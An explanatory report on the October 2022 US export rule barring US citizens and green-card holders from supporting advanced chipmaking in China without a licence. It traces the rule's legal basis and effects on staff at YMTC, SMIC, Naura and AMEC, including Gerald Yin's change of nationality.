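# US citizens and green-card holders leaving Chinese chip companies after the October 2022 export rules

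## What the October 2022 rule forbade US persons to do

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced that US citizens, green-card holders and other "US persons" would need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. The requirement took effect on October 12. By the next day, as Gordon reported in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (2022), Naura, a Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing machines, had told its American staff to stop research work, and ASML, a Dutch maker of such machines, had told its US-based staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Resignations followed at YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips.

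Chinese chip companies employed many Americans. The companies had grown quickly by hiring people from American, South Korean and Taiwanese firms, as Tom's Hardware noted in *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work*. Several of their top executives had worked in the US chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China, as Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*. According to Mezha.Media's summary, Wall Street Journal reporters used company filings and websites to count at least 43 US citizens in top posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Almost all had previously spent years in Silicon Valley. The count excludes ordinary engineers and unlisted companies.

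Such people are hard to replace because a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) depends on staff who know its machines. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most suppliers around the big fabs in Taiwan and South Korea keep their own people on site to find and fix faults.

Washington wanted to slow China's advanced chipmaking as well as keep finished chips out of the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote in the rule's preamble that China was using supercomputers and artificial intelligence to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons systems, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that China was using AI to monitor its own citizens. These uses all depend on advanced chips, and BIS objected in particular to China's ability to make them domestically. Three weeks earlier, Jake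 Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued in a speech quoted by CSIS that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

The first Trump administration mainly restricted exports to individual companies, such as Huawei, by adding them to the Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). This is the BIS list of organisations to which exports need a special licence. The 2022 rule covered every advanced fab in China, whoever owned it.

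### From weapons programmes to chip factories

In 1991, BIS began to restrict what US persons could do for foreign weapons programmes, and a 1994 executive order directed it to continue, as BIS set out in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). A US person needed a licence to help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or with missiles, even if the work involved no American product and no blacklisted company. Controls on people were therefore three decades old by October 2022, although Gordon described the rule as the first time that export controls on China had extended to people.

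These controls generally applied only to people who knew what their work was for. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, covers what US persons may do. *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*, the 2011 version of that section in the Code of Federal Regulations, banned exports where the person "knows" that the item will serve one of the listed weapons.

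Congress wrote the controls into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and added foreign military intelligence services to the list. BIS then rewrote § 744.6 to match, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It replaced "export" and "reexport" with shipping and transmitting, so that the section clearly covered foreign-made goods. It also extended the section from work that "will directly assist" a weapons programme to work that "will support" one, though a US person still had to know that the work would do so.

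By 2022 BIS had concluded that this condition exempted too much activity from licensing. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, and BIS argued that it had become harder to tell which products were meant for weapons. An American engineer who maintains a machine in a Chinese fab may not know where the chips end up, and under the old test that engineer needed no licence.

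BIS got round the problem by using a power already in § 744.6. The agency may "inform" US persons that an activity *could* involve support for a weapons use, and from then on they need a licence whether or not they know of any such use. It can do this privately by sending a letter to a single company. Several US companies reportedly received such letters in the summer of 2022 about their exports to China, according to the law firm Akin Gump's guide to the rule, *BIS Imposes New Controls to Limit the Development and Production* (2022). BIS can also inform everybody at once by amending the regulations. It did this in October, adding § 744.6(c)(2) to notify all US persons that helping advanced chip production in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction.

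The rule's legal basis is narrower than the policy behind it. Congress had authorised controls on what US persons do for weapons of mass destruction, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and military intelligence services, but the list did not include chips, AI or surveillance. BIS therefore had to link chips to weapons, which it did by citing the computing power needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. The link is real but loose, because BIS did not have to show that any particular fab had ever supplied a weapons programme, and the rule covered even fabs that made only phone processors.

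### Foreign tools in American hands

The new paragraph applies only to items that are *not* subject to the EAR, because BIS covered the others in a parallel section of the same rule, § 744.23. Goods, software and technology are subject to the EAR if US export law already covers them because of their origin, their US content or the US technology used to make them. Under § 744.23, anyone, American or not, now needed a licence to send such an item to an advanced fab in China.

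US law did not cover some machines, spare parts and software, such as a Japanese tool with too little American content to count. BIS could not regulate the tool itself, but it could regulate an American who shipped or repaired it, and did so through § 744.6(c)(2). Together, the two sections covered American goods regardless of who handled them, and foreign goods when an American handled them. Neither section covered a Japanese engineer who maintained a purely Japanese machine.

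In the EAR's list of definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts as a US person, for this section:

- any US citizen, permanent resident (green-card holder) or protected refugee or asylee;
- any company or other body organised under US law, including its foreign branches;
- anyone who is in the United States.

US citizens and green-card holders are US persons "no matter where located or employed", according to the law firm Covington. A green-card holder working for a Shanghai company is therefore still a US person. A Chinese citizen without a green card is a US person only while in the United States.

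Without a licence, US persons could no longer ship or transfer an item, facilitate a shipment or transfer, or service an item. Transfers within China count too, so a delivery from a Chinese toolmaker to a Chinese fab can fall under the rule if a US person handles it.

The three activities do not include employment, and Cao noticed at the time that the announcement did not mention it. For weapons programmes proper, § 744.6 defines support much more widely. The current text, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the programme. The chip paragraphs contain no such words. Tom's Hardware went further than the text when it reported that the rule prohibited US citizens from working in Chinese chip production. A US citizen could hold a job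 at a Chinese fab, although the rule restricted certain things the job might involve.

Companies had reasons to read the rule broadly. BIS had not defined "facilitate" or "servicing". Akin Gump suggested that companies might look for guidance to the US Treasury's sanctions rules, though these do not bind BIS. Under those rules, an American facilitates a deal by passing a foreign colleague a purchase order that sanctions bar the American from taking, or by changing company policy to let a foreign affiliate go ahead. If BIS took the same view, an American executive at a Chinese fab could have almost no part in buying equipment. An engineer who repaired a foreign machine there needed a licence on any reading. The text did not make clear whether someone who designed circuits or adjusted a production recipe needed one too. BIS later narrowed the rule's scope in a clarification of October 28, 2022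 and in exclusions added in 2023.

### Which fabs the rule covered

A fab counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips (processors and the like) with non-planar transistors, which rise above the wafer's surface instead of lying flat in it, or logic chips from a production process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer;
- NAND memory, the kind that stores files in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 layers or more;
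- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, the half-pitch being half the distance from one repeated feature on the chip to the next.

Under the regulation, a logic chip qualifies if it is non-planar or if it is made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), combines the two criteria, describing non-planar chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below.

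The test applies to the whole building because the EAR define a facility as a building or outdoor area. As Akin Gump pointed out, the rule therefore covers an older production line in the same building as an advanced one. An American who serviced foreign machines on that older line needed a licence, even if the line made only ordinary chips.

Often an outsider cannot tell what a fab makes, and BIS provided for that as well. How much a US person had to know depended on the item:

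| Item, not subject to the EAR | Destination | What the US person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Any item at all | An advanced fab in China | That the item will help to develop or produce chips there |
| Chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology matching an entry on the US control list | Any fab in China | That the item will help to develop or produce chips there, but not whether the fab is advanced |
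| Certain deposition machines, which lay thin films on wafers, with their software and technology | Anywhere in China | Nothing about the use is necessary |

The rule in the middle row required a licence even when a US person did not know whether the fab was advanced, whereas under the weapons rules such ignorance had generally protected them. A US person had to establish that a Chinese fab was *not* advanced before working on foreign chipmaking equipment there without a licence. The entries in question cover most chipmaking equipment and related materials and software, so this requirement affected almost anyone who dealt with production machinery.

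### Licences, dates and penalties

BIS could in principle grant a licence, but for Chinese-owned fabs it set a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant made an unusually strong case. It said it would review applications case by case if the company running the fab was headquartered in the United States or in one of the allied and partner countries on the EAR's lists A:5 and A:6. In those cases, BIS would consider the level of the technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans.

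The exception depended on who owned the fab, and the nationality of the US person's employer made no difference at this stage. An American working for ASML therefore faced the presumption of denial for servicing a machine at a Chinese-owned advanced fab, even though the Netherlands is an ally, but would get a case-by-case review for the same work at a South Korean company's fab in China. BIS had also made the standing licence exceptions elsewhere in the EAR unavailable for work for fabs.

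These controls came at short notice. BIS brought the equipment controls into force on October 7, the controls on US persons on October 12 and those on advanced computing chips on October 21. According to the eCFR's amendment history, the Federal Register published the rule on October 13, a day after the controls on US persons took effect. BIS accepted public comments until December 12, by which time all the controls were in force. It allowed shipments already on their way to continue until November 7 and issued a temporary general licence that protected some supply chains running through China, but it offered no comparable transition for US citizens already working in Chinese fabs.

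Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, an individual who wilfully violates the export regulations faces a fine of up to $1,000,000, up to 20 years in prison, or both. Even if the violation was not wilful, the civil fine can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Causing, commanding or approving someone else's violation is also unlawful, so a manager who told an American engineer to keep servicing a machine was also taking a risk.

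BIS expected few licence applications under these restrictions. It forecast five a year under § 744.6(c)(2)(i), the paragraph on shipping foreign items to advanced fabs, compared with 1,700 extra applications a year for the whole October package. Of those 1,700, 1,600 concerned advanced computing chips and the products that contain them.

BIS's figure of five is not comparable with the Wall Street Journal's count of 43 executives, because BIS was estimating licence applications, and only for the shipping paragraph. It published no separate figure for facilitating or servicing, which mattered more to engineers inside a fab. Few people would bother to apply for a licence that BIS had announced it would presumptively refuse. The forecast is decent evidence that BIS expected few US persons to carry on under licence, but much weaker evidence that it expected the rule to affect only a handful of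 people, since the forecast would not include anyone who stopped work or quit.

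## Chip factories: YMTC, SMIC and the suppliers who withdrew their staff

There is no reliable count of the Americans who left Chinese chip companies because of the rule. The figures that circulated in October 2022 measure how many Americans worked there when BIS announced the rule.

The Wall Street Journal made the most careful count, finding at least 43 American executives in the filings and websites of listed companies. According to Jeong, in *What about US export controls*, some of the 43 had come to China through the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Chinese government started in 2008 to recruit highly qualified people from abroad. Cao similarly reviewed executives' published profiles and found "dozens" of US citizens.

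The Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the number in the hundreds. Manners (2022) reports in *US restricts Sea Turtles in chip industry* that this estimate included engineers as well as executives. Gordon also cites the estimate but does not explain how Nikkei reached it.

Counts of executives are a poor guide to the factories. Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges amid Restrictions from U.S* names 36 executives at 18 companies, most of which design chips or supply tools and materials. The list omits YMTC, the memory maker with the best-documented departures, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

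IR Insider's *Chinese Americans Fired in Semiconductor Industry Exodus* says that more than 200 Chinese Americans, most of them executives and managers, had left China by October 18. The article gives no source for this figure, which is hard to reconcile with the Journal's much lower count of executives.

### The claim that everyone resigned overnight

Within a week of the announcement, the Twitter user @lidangzzz wrote that every American executive and engineer in China's chip factories had resigned the day before, and that Chinese chipmaking had been "reduced to zero overnight". Jordan Schneider, who writes the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated the thread into English, and it went viral. The forum post *Is Biden wrecking the Chinese semi-conductor industry?* (2022) reproduces his translation.

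The claim was wrong. More than a week later, YMTC was still asking American staff to leave, and a state-backed chipmaker in Shanghai was still negotiating with several Americans who did not want to give up their passports. The Shanghai company had told its US staff to work from home in the meantime, according to Fudzilla's summary of a Financial Times report. Production did not stop either. SMIC used 79.5% of its capacity in the last quarter of 2022, a decline it blamed on weak demand for consumer electronics, Caixin Global (2023) reported.

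Some Americans resigned early. Asia Times cited Chinese media reports of many resignations. Evertiq relayed a statement by the research firm IDTechEx that American workers had reportedly quit one after another at YMTC, the memory maker ChangXin (CXMT) and two smaller sites. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives a number.

The thread was more accurate about foreign suppliers, many of whom did stop work within days. Schneider himself saw "a grain of truth" in it but thought it might overstate the effect over the following years. He guessed that companies such as Lam Research, an American toolmaker, had paused servicing while they checked what the law allowed.

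### YMTC and Simon Yang

Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC), a state-backed company in Wuhan, makes NAND memory chips, which hold more data when they have more layers of memory cells. In 2018 YMTC could make only 32-layer chips, while foreign rivals were selling chips with 92 or 96 layers, according to TrendForce's *Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up may Fizzle* (2022). By 2020 it could mass-produce 128-layer chips, the level at which the October rule later applied. In the third quarter of 2022 it released a product with an estimated 232 layers, as many as the leading foreign makers offered.

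Simon Yang, a US passport holder, ran the company throughout that period. He earned his doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State and had been a research and manufacturing director at Intel, according to *Simon Yang*, his biography on the website of the industry association SEMI. He was also a founding member of SMIC in 2001.

Yang stepped down as chief executive at the end of September 2022, about a week before BIS announced the rule. He stayed on as deputy chairman, and Chen Nanxiang became chairman and acting chief executive. The South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC replaces CEO* cites a Taiwanese website that attributed the change to "personal reasons". Two people later told the Financial Times that growing pressure from Washington had triggered it.

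That pressure went beyond the rule on US persons. American lawmakers had been pushing for sanctions on YMTC itself, and pushed harder after news that Apple might use its memory in iPhones. Yang may have seen new restrictions coming, but his move is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because he moved before the rule and kept a senior post. Thubron noted in *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* that it was unclear, when the Financial Times published its report, whether he would have to give up that post too.

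The Financial Times reported on October 24, 2022 that YMTC had asked its American employees in core technical positions to leave, according to Reuters' summary, *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022). Four people close to the company told the newspaper that several employees had already left, but it was unclear how many US citizens and green-card holders would have to follow. YMTC has not published a total.

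A person familiar with events at YMTC told the newspaper that asking staff to resign was necessary for the company and protected the employees from personal risk. A senior YMTC engineer said that some of the Americans had been key to the company's breakthroughs in NAND production, but that it could not avoid losing them. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, also said American staff had played a key role in YMTC's progress. Neither the engineer nor TrendForce specified which steps in the process depended on them, so it is hard to judge how much of their knowledge other YMTC engineers already shared.

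Some headlines went well beyond this. Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* mentions only employees "in core tech positions" in its first sentence. The company had asked them to leave, which is not quite the same as firing them. Fox Business also wrote that several employees had already left the country, but the original report said they had left the company.

A week after the rule came out, YMTC was offering new graduates generous salaries and the right to buy a home in Wuhan at 40% below the market price, according to an article on the website of the consultancy Yole Group. These graduates could not quickly replace people with decades of experience at Intel or Applied Materials.

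### How the toolmakers withdrew

Foreign suppliers moved faster than YMTC did. In Sixth Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions*, a report from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, investors said that Lam Research stopped supplying parts and equipment to its Chinese clients on October 10 and that all its engineers at those clients left the country. By October 12, Lam and two other American toolmakers, Applied Materials and KLA, had begun pulling their employees out of YMTC or were preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*.

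A memory industry source told Caixin that Chinese fabs could do basic maintenance without the suppliers' engineers, but that some equipment needs replacing every couple of years and poor replacements would eventually affect the existing lines. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep certain lines running in the short run on stockpiled components.

On October 7, BIS also put YMTC on its Unverified List, which restricts what companies can buy if BIS has been unable to check how they use American products. Bloomberg could not establish whether the toolmakers were withdrawing staff because of that listing or because of the other restrictions. *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they stopped selling YMTC new tools and supporting its installed ones at the same time.

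The engineer's nationality often made little difference to the American toolmakers, because § 744.23 covered their mostly American machines and parts. Lam could not comply by replacing an American engineer with a Chinese one who carried the same parts.

The rule for US persons affected ASML much more directly. ASML told its US staff not to support customers in China, even indirectly, until further notice, according to RSIS's *The US Talents Sanctions* (2022), a commentary from a Singapore research school. RSIS dates the message to October 7, the day of the announcement, but Gordon, writing on October 13, dates it to October 12. The order covered every Chinese customer, including fabs that made only older chips, but it did not apply to ASML's many non-American employees.

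The withdrawal was expensive for the suppliers. China provided 33% of Applied Materials' revenue, 35% of Lam's and 26% of KLA's, according to figures from the research firm ICwise quoted by Caixin. Applied Materials estimated that the new regulations would cut its sales by about $400 million, give or take $150 million, in the quarter ending in October 2022, S&P Global reported. The company expected total sales of about $6.4 billion that quarter. The estimate does not separate lost service work from machines the company could no longer ship.

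### SMIC's thin record

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes logic chips to other companies' designs and was already producing at 14 nanometres, so the rule covered its most advanced work. A chip-design executive from outside SMIC told Caixin in October 2022 that some of SMIC's key technical experts might have to leave. The state-backed Shanghai chipmaker in the Financial Times report might have been SMIC, but the description fits other companies too.

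SMIC's statements suggest little disruption among its staff. In a filing on November 10, 2022, the company acknowledged that the new rules had "an adverse impact on our production and operation", according to Zhang (2022), in *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Predicts Quarterly Revenue Drop Following US Export Controls*. It expected revenue to fall by 13% to 15% that quarter, and blamed weak demand for phones and consumer electronics and the time some customers needed to interpret the rules, not staff departures.

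On the earnings call, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun described SMIC's supply of talent as the best it had ever had. He attributed this to a strong intake of graduates and to the pandemic, which had reduced staff turnover, Lin reports in *SMIC increases capex to secure equipment, talent not affected by US restrictions*. Zhao had an interest in reassuring investors, and a growing workforce could also hide the loss of a few senior engineers.

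SMIC employed 2,326 research and development staff at the end of 2022, up from 1,758 a year earlier, according to its annual report. The report attributes the risk of losing technical staff to competition among China's growing number of chip companies. Its section on geopolitics lists American measures from 2020 and 2021 but does not mention the rule on US persons. Jerry Yang writes in *SMIC weighed down by talent shortage and reliance on mature nodes* that the loss of talent slowed in 2022 as SMIC improved pay and benefits.

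Several senior people did leave SMIC around this time, but their cases have other explanations:

- Chiang Shang-Yi, the vice-chairman, had resigned before the rule existed, only 11 months after joining, as Verdict reported.
- Zhou Meisheng, the head of research and development, retired in 2022. She was a Singaporean citizen, according to Deng, in *Retired SMIC veteran joins China's top memory chip maker CXMT*, and later reportedly took charge of research at another Chinese chipmaker.
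- Gao Yonggang, the chairman, resigned in 2023 because of a "job adjustment", the explanation quoted in Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Loses Chairman in Latest Executive Exit*.

Liang Mong Song, SMIC's other co-chief executive, who led the team behind its 7-nanometre process, stayed. Lin presents this as notable given the restrictions but does not give Liang's citizenship, so it is unclear whether the rule applied to him.

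### YMTC's recovery

In November 2022 TrendForce warned that YMTC's efforts to catch up might fail. The company could struggle to get the equipment for 232-layer chips, or even for more 128-layer ones, and it was losing experienced people. If both problems persisted, TrendForce expected the gap with foreign makers to widen again.

BIS added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022. Soon afterwards, the company was laying off up to 10% of its nearly 6,000 workers, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts 'Hundreds' Of Staff*. Evertiq's *YMTC to slash 10% of the workforce* reports that the company had rated these workers as underperforming in their annual reviews.

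In the second quarter of 2026, YMTC shipped 16.5% of the world's NAND, more than Kioxia or Micron and behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Kwon's *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (2026). It ranked fifth by revenue because it sold relatively few of the expensive products that data centres buy. Its share of worldwide NAND revenue still rose from 9% to 14% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. TechNode's *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies* (2026) gives a similar rise, from 8% to 13%.

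In the first quarter of 2026, YMTC earned a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan (about $5 billion) on revenue of 47.0 billion yuan. This profit exceeded its combined profit from all previous years, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). High memory prices probably explain much of the profit margin of about 71%, so the market-share figures are a better measure of YMTC's progress. The company now aims to be the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027, according to Wang's *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (2026).

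YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then bonds the two together, a method it calls Xtacking. Kwon reports that this has helped YMTC add layers with its existing equipment, and so work around the American limits on new tools.

YMTC's growth disproves the viral thread's prediction of annihilation, but losing the American engineers may still have slowed that growth. The 232-layer product was already out when they left, so the company kept the results of much of their work. Any damage would more likely show up as delays to later generations of chips, and nobody outside YMTC knows how quickly those would otherwise have arrived.

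Other shocks in the same months make the effect of the departures even harder to isolate, since any of them could also have caused a delay at YMTC in 2023. The equipment ban came on the same day as the rule on US persons. A person close to local policymakers told Caixin that some machines came only from American companies and that Chinese production lines could not run without them. YMTC's plan to expand its 128-layer line and begin trial production at 232 layers would have been in trouble even if every American had stayed. The Entity List then restricted YMTC's purchases further. Global sales of memory chips also fell by 10% in 2022, according to the article on Yole Group's website.

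Separating them would take internal records showing, for example, how production yields changed in teams that lost Americans compared with teams that did not. As a private company, YMTC did not even have to publish its financial results at the time.

### SMIC after the rule

SMIC's sales do not settle the question either, because most of its business lay outside the rule's thresholds and would have held up or declined regardless of what happened to the engineers on the advanced lines. Revenue rose 33.6% in 2022 to a record $7.2 billion, which Pan attributes to strong demand for older kinds of chip. For 2023, SMIC forecast a fall of more than 10%, during a downturn in consumer electronics.

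In May 2026, SMIC received the first regulatory approval to buy the 49% of its subsidiary SMIC North that it did not own, for about 40.6 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A* (2026). It was the biggest acquisition in the history of China's contract chipmaking industry, but it is not a good measure of how advanced SMIC's chips had become.

The advanced production lines are a better test, and they kept advancing at first. SMIC had reportedly developed a 7-nanometre process before October 2022. Within a year of the rule, it was using an improved version to make the main chip for Huawei's new flagship phone, which SemiAnalysis took as proof that the American thresholds would not hold China back. SemiAnalysis also noted that Chinese companies were still importing billions of dollars of advanced chipmaking equipment.

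Progress beyond 7 nanometres was harder, and the documented difficulties concern machines. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, with a presumption of denial for export licences covering items needed only for chips at 10 nanometres and below, so it had been short of the best tools for almost two years when the rule on US persons took effect. Fortune (2024) reported in November that engineers on at least one trial line in China had replaced Chinese equipment with foreign machines to get a reasonable output. Without the most advanced lithography machines, chipmakers have to print each fine layer in several passes (multi-patterning), and every extra pass raises the cost and the risk of defects. Experienced engineers can reduce those defects, so a shortage of people might have made the shortage of machines worse, though no published figures show by how much.

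## Chinese toolmakers: Naura, AMEC and the choice of citizenship

Chinese fabs that could no longer buy American machines turned to Chinese toolmakers, which employed Americans too. Two of the biggest reacted to the rule in opposite ways. Naura, in Beijing, took its American engineers off development work within days. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), in Shanghai, continued as before under its American founder and chief executive.

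### Naura's stop-work notice

Pan reported in *Tech war* on October 13, 2022 that Naura had told its American engineers in China, in an internal notice, to immediately stop research and development on both components and whole machines. Pan relied on one unnamed source who knew of the decision, and Naura did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The notice reportedly took people off projects but did not dismiss them. It also concerned design work, and it was unclear whether the rule covered such work until BIS later addressed the question.

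Naura had another reason to be careful, because BIS had put one of its subsidiaries on the Unverified List on the same day as YMTC. The subsidiary brought in only 0.5% of Naura's revenue, but Naura's share price fell 20% that week. Trade officials from the US embassy reportedly met Naura's executives later in October, and BIS took the subsidiary off the list in December. Two years later, BIS put Naura itself on the Entity List.

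It is not publicly known how many engineers received the notice, or whether they later left, changed jobs within the company or went back to their old work.

### AMEC carries on

Gerald Yin (Yin Zhiyao in Chinese) spent 20 years at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, where he ran the business for plasma etchers, the machines that carve fine patterns into a wafer. He founded AMEC in 2004, when he was about 60, according to *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (Song, 2025).

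On October 25, 2022, AMEC announced that its research, production and sales were all normal, according to SCMP's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. It was the first Chinese chip company with Americans on its board to play down the rule. The company posted the statement on WeChat rather than through the stock exchange, where its directors are legally responsible for what it publishes. AMEC did not explain in the statement how its American executives were complying.

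Yin and a deputy general manager, Du Zhiyou, also an American, sold shares worth 88.4 million yuan ($12.3 million) between mid-August and the end of September, just before BIS announced the rule. Responding to press reports about the sales, AMEC denied that its executives had known the rule was coming and called the suggestion "deliberate conjecture and misleading".

The dates support AMEC. The company listed in July 2019, and its executives could not sell their shares for three years. Six of them, including three Americans, then filed a plan to sell up to 0.4% of the company over three months from late July 2022. They therefore disclosed the sales as soon as they could sell, more than two months before the rule.

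### The core technical staff

Companies listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, including AMEC, have to name their "core technical personnel". AMEC's filings, published under its Chinese short name, 中微公司, therefore show how that group changed.

In August 2023, AMEC removed three US citizens, Du, Mai Shiyi and Li Tianxiao, from its list of core technical staff and added six other people. The company said that the three men's duties had changed, and that they would stay but no longer take part in developing core technology. It also said that they had already handed over their work and that the change would not harm its research (中微公司, 2023).

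Two more Americans, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, left AMEC's list of core technical personnel in September 2024, citing "personal reasons", according to the company's notice, *关于副总经理、核心技术人员变动的公告* (中微公司, 2024). Ni also gave up his post as deputy general manager. Both had joined in August 2004, the year Yin founded the company, and both remained employees. AMEC did not specify their new roles, Shen noted in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*. AMEC had mentioned giving up research in its 2023 notice, but did not do so in this one.

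Working backwards from the names gives the make-up of the group at each stage:

| Date | Core technical staff | US citizens among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| After the August 2023 change | 9 | 3 |
| After the September 2024 change | 7 | Yin at most |
| March 2026 | 8 | None |

When the rule came out, everyone in AMEC's core technical group was American. A notice like Naura's would have sidelined all of them, including the chief executive.

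The table also makes the departures harder to interpret than the headlines suggested. Everyone on the original list was American, so anyone who left it would have been American, whatever the reason. Age may also explain the 2023 changes. Mai was born in 1947 and had stopped being a vice-president in 2020, and Li and Du were in their mid-sixties. Du and Zhu Xinping, whom AMEC lists as Taiwanese, both resigned as deputy general managers in August 2023 for personal reasons.

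The six newcomers' nationalities are more telling. They came from China, Taiwan and Singapore, and none was American. That is consistent with AMEC reducing its exposure to the rule, but also with it promoting a younger generation of engineers who had built their careers in Asia. AMEC's filings give neither explanation. They also list nationality but not US residence, so they would not show whether a Singaporean or Taiwanese engineer held a green card and was therefore a US person.

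In March 2026, AMEC still had a US citizen, Jin Ju, as deputy general manager, according to its share plan (中微公司, 2026). The plan also included other foreign employees, whom the company considered important to its research and business development.

### Giving up a passport or a green card

An American at a Chinese toolmaker could permanently remove the legal risk by ceasing to be a US person. This meant giving up US citizenship or permanent residence and staying out of the United States, where the rule covers everyone.

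To renounce citizenship, an American has to appear in person before a US consular officer abroad and swear an oath. The officer checks that the person understands the consequences and is acting freely, then sends the case to the State Department, which issues a certificate of loss of nationality if it approves. The fee was $2,350 in 2022. Many consulates had long waiting lists for appointments after the pandemic, and approval could take months more. Nobody could realistically finish the process in the five days before the rule took effect.

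China's nationality law makes the decision harder. The law, passed in 1980, does not recognise dual nationality, and Chinese citizens who settle abroad and take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one. An engineer who had become American therefore had no Chinese passport to fall back on. Former citizens can apply to the Ministry of Public Security to restore their Chinese nationality, but if the ministry approves, they may not keep a foreign one. China's policy against dual nationality goes back to the 1950s, when Beijing wanted to reassure Southeast Asian governments that their large ethnic Chinese populations would not owe loyalty to two states.

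Someone who renounces US citizenship first could be stateless while the ministry decides. Under US law, Americans also lose their citizenship if they take another nationality intending to give up the American one, though the State Department still has to certify the loss.

For wealthy people, tax can cost far more than the fee. Under section 877A of the Internal Revenue Code, the United States treats certain people who renounce as if they had sold everything they owned, anywhere in the world, the day before. The tax applies to anyone who meets one of three tests:

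- a net worth of at least $2 million;
- an average US income tax bill above a threshold ($178,000 a year for people leaving in 2022) over the previous five years;
- failure to certify five years of compliance with US tax law.

In 2022 the first $767,000 of gains was exempt. Above that, long-term gains are taxable at up to 20%, usually with a further 3.8% on investment income. People can postpone payment until they sell an asset, but they must provide security and pay interest. Unvested share awards can also count, which matters in an industry that pays engineers partly in shares. If people in this group later leave money to children living in the United States, the children may owe 40% tax on it.

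An engineer with modest savings might owe nothing, while a founder with shares worth many millions could owe a great deal without having sold any.

A green card is easier to give up than citizenship. Its holder can mail Form I-407 to the US immigration service, with no oath, interview or fee. A Chinese citizen who gives one up does not need a new nationality. But the same exit tax can apply to anyone who has held the card in at least eight of the previous 15 tax years. Moving to Shanghai and letting the card expire does not reliably end permanent residence, so an engineer who never sent the form might still be a US person.

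### Gerald Yin becomes Chinese again

AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed Yin as an American, the 2023 report omitted his nationality, and the 2024 report, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese (Song and Zhang, 2025, *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*).

A table of executives' share awards in AMEC's August 2023 filings still listed Yin as American. If that entry was up to date, he changed his nationality between then and April 2025, and had run the company as an American for at least ten months after the rule took effect.

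AMEC gave no reason for the change. Zhang links it to the US controls and a wider turn towards domestic technology, which is plausible but is Zhang's interpretation. Yin was also about 80 and had lived and worked in China for two decades.

In January 2026 Yin announced plans to sell up to 290,000 shares, or 0.046% of the company, between January 30 and April 29. The notice, 中微公司's *董事、高级管理人员减持股份计划公告* (2026), explains that he had returned to Chinese nationality and needed to deal with the related taxes. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) also attributes the sale to his giving up US citizenship. The notice does not specify whether he owed the taxes to the United States or China.

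AMEC's shares averaged about 338 yuan over the 60 trading days before the end of March, so the full sale would have raised about 98 million yuan ($14 million). By comparison, a 20% tax on the full value of the 4.3 million or so shares Yin held directly in April 2025, when the price was 190 yuan, would have come to roughly 165 million yuan. The actual US bill could be very different, because it would depend on when he gave up his citizenship, what he had paid for the shares and what else he owned. He would have kept most of his stake either way, since he still owned 0.664% of AMEC before the planned sale.

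### Growth since the rule

AMEC's revenue has more than doubled since the rule came out, according to 中微公司's *2024 年年度报告* (2025) and the company's 2025 results:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion yuan | 4.74 | 6.26 | 9.07 | 12.38 |
| Research spending as a share of revenue | 19.6% | 20.2% | 27.1% | 30.2% |

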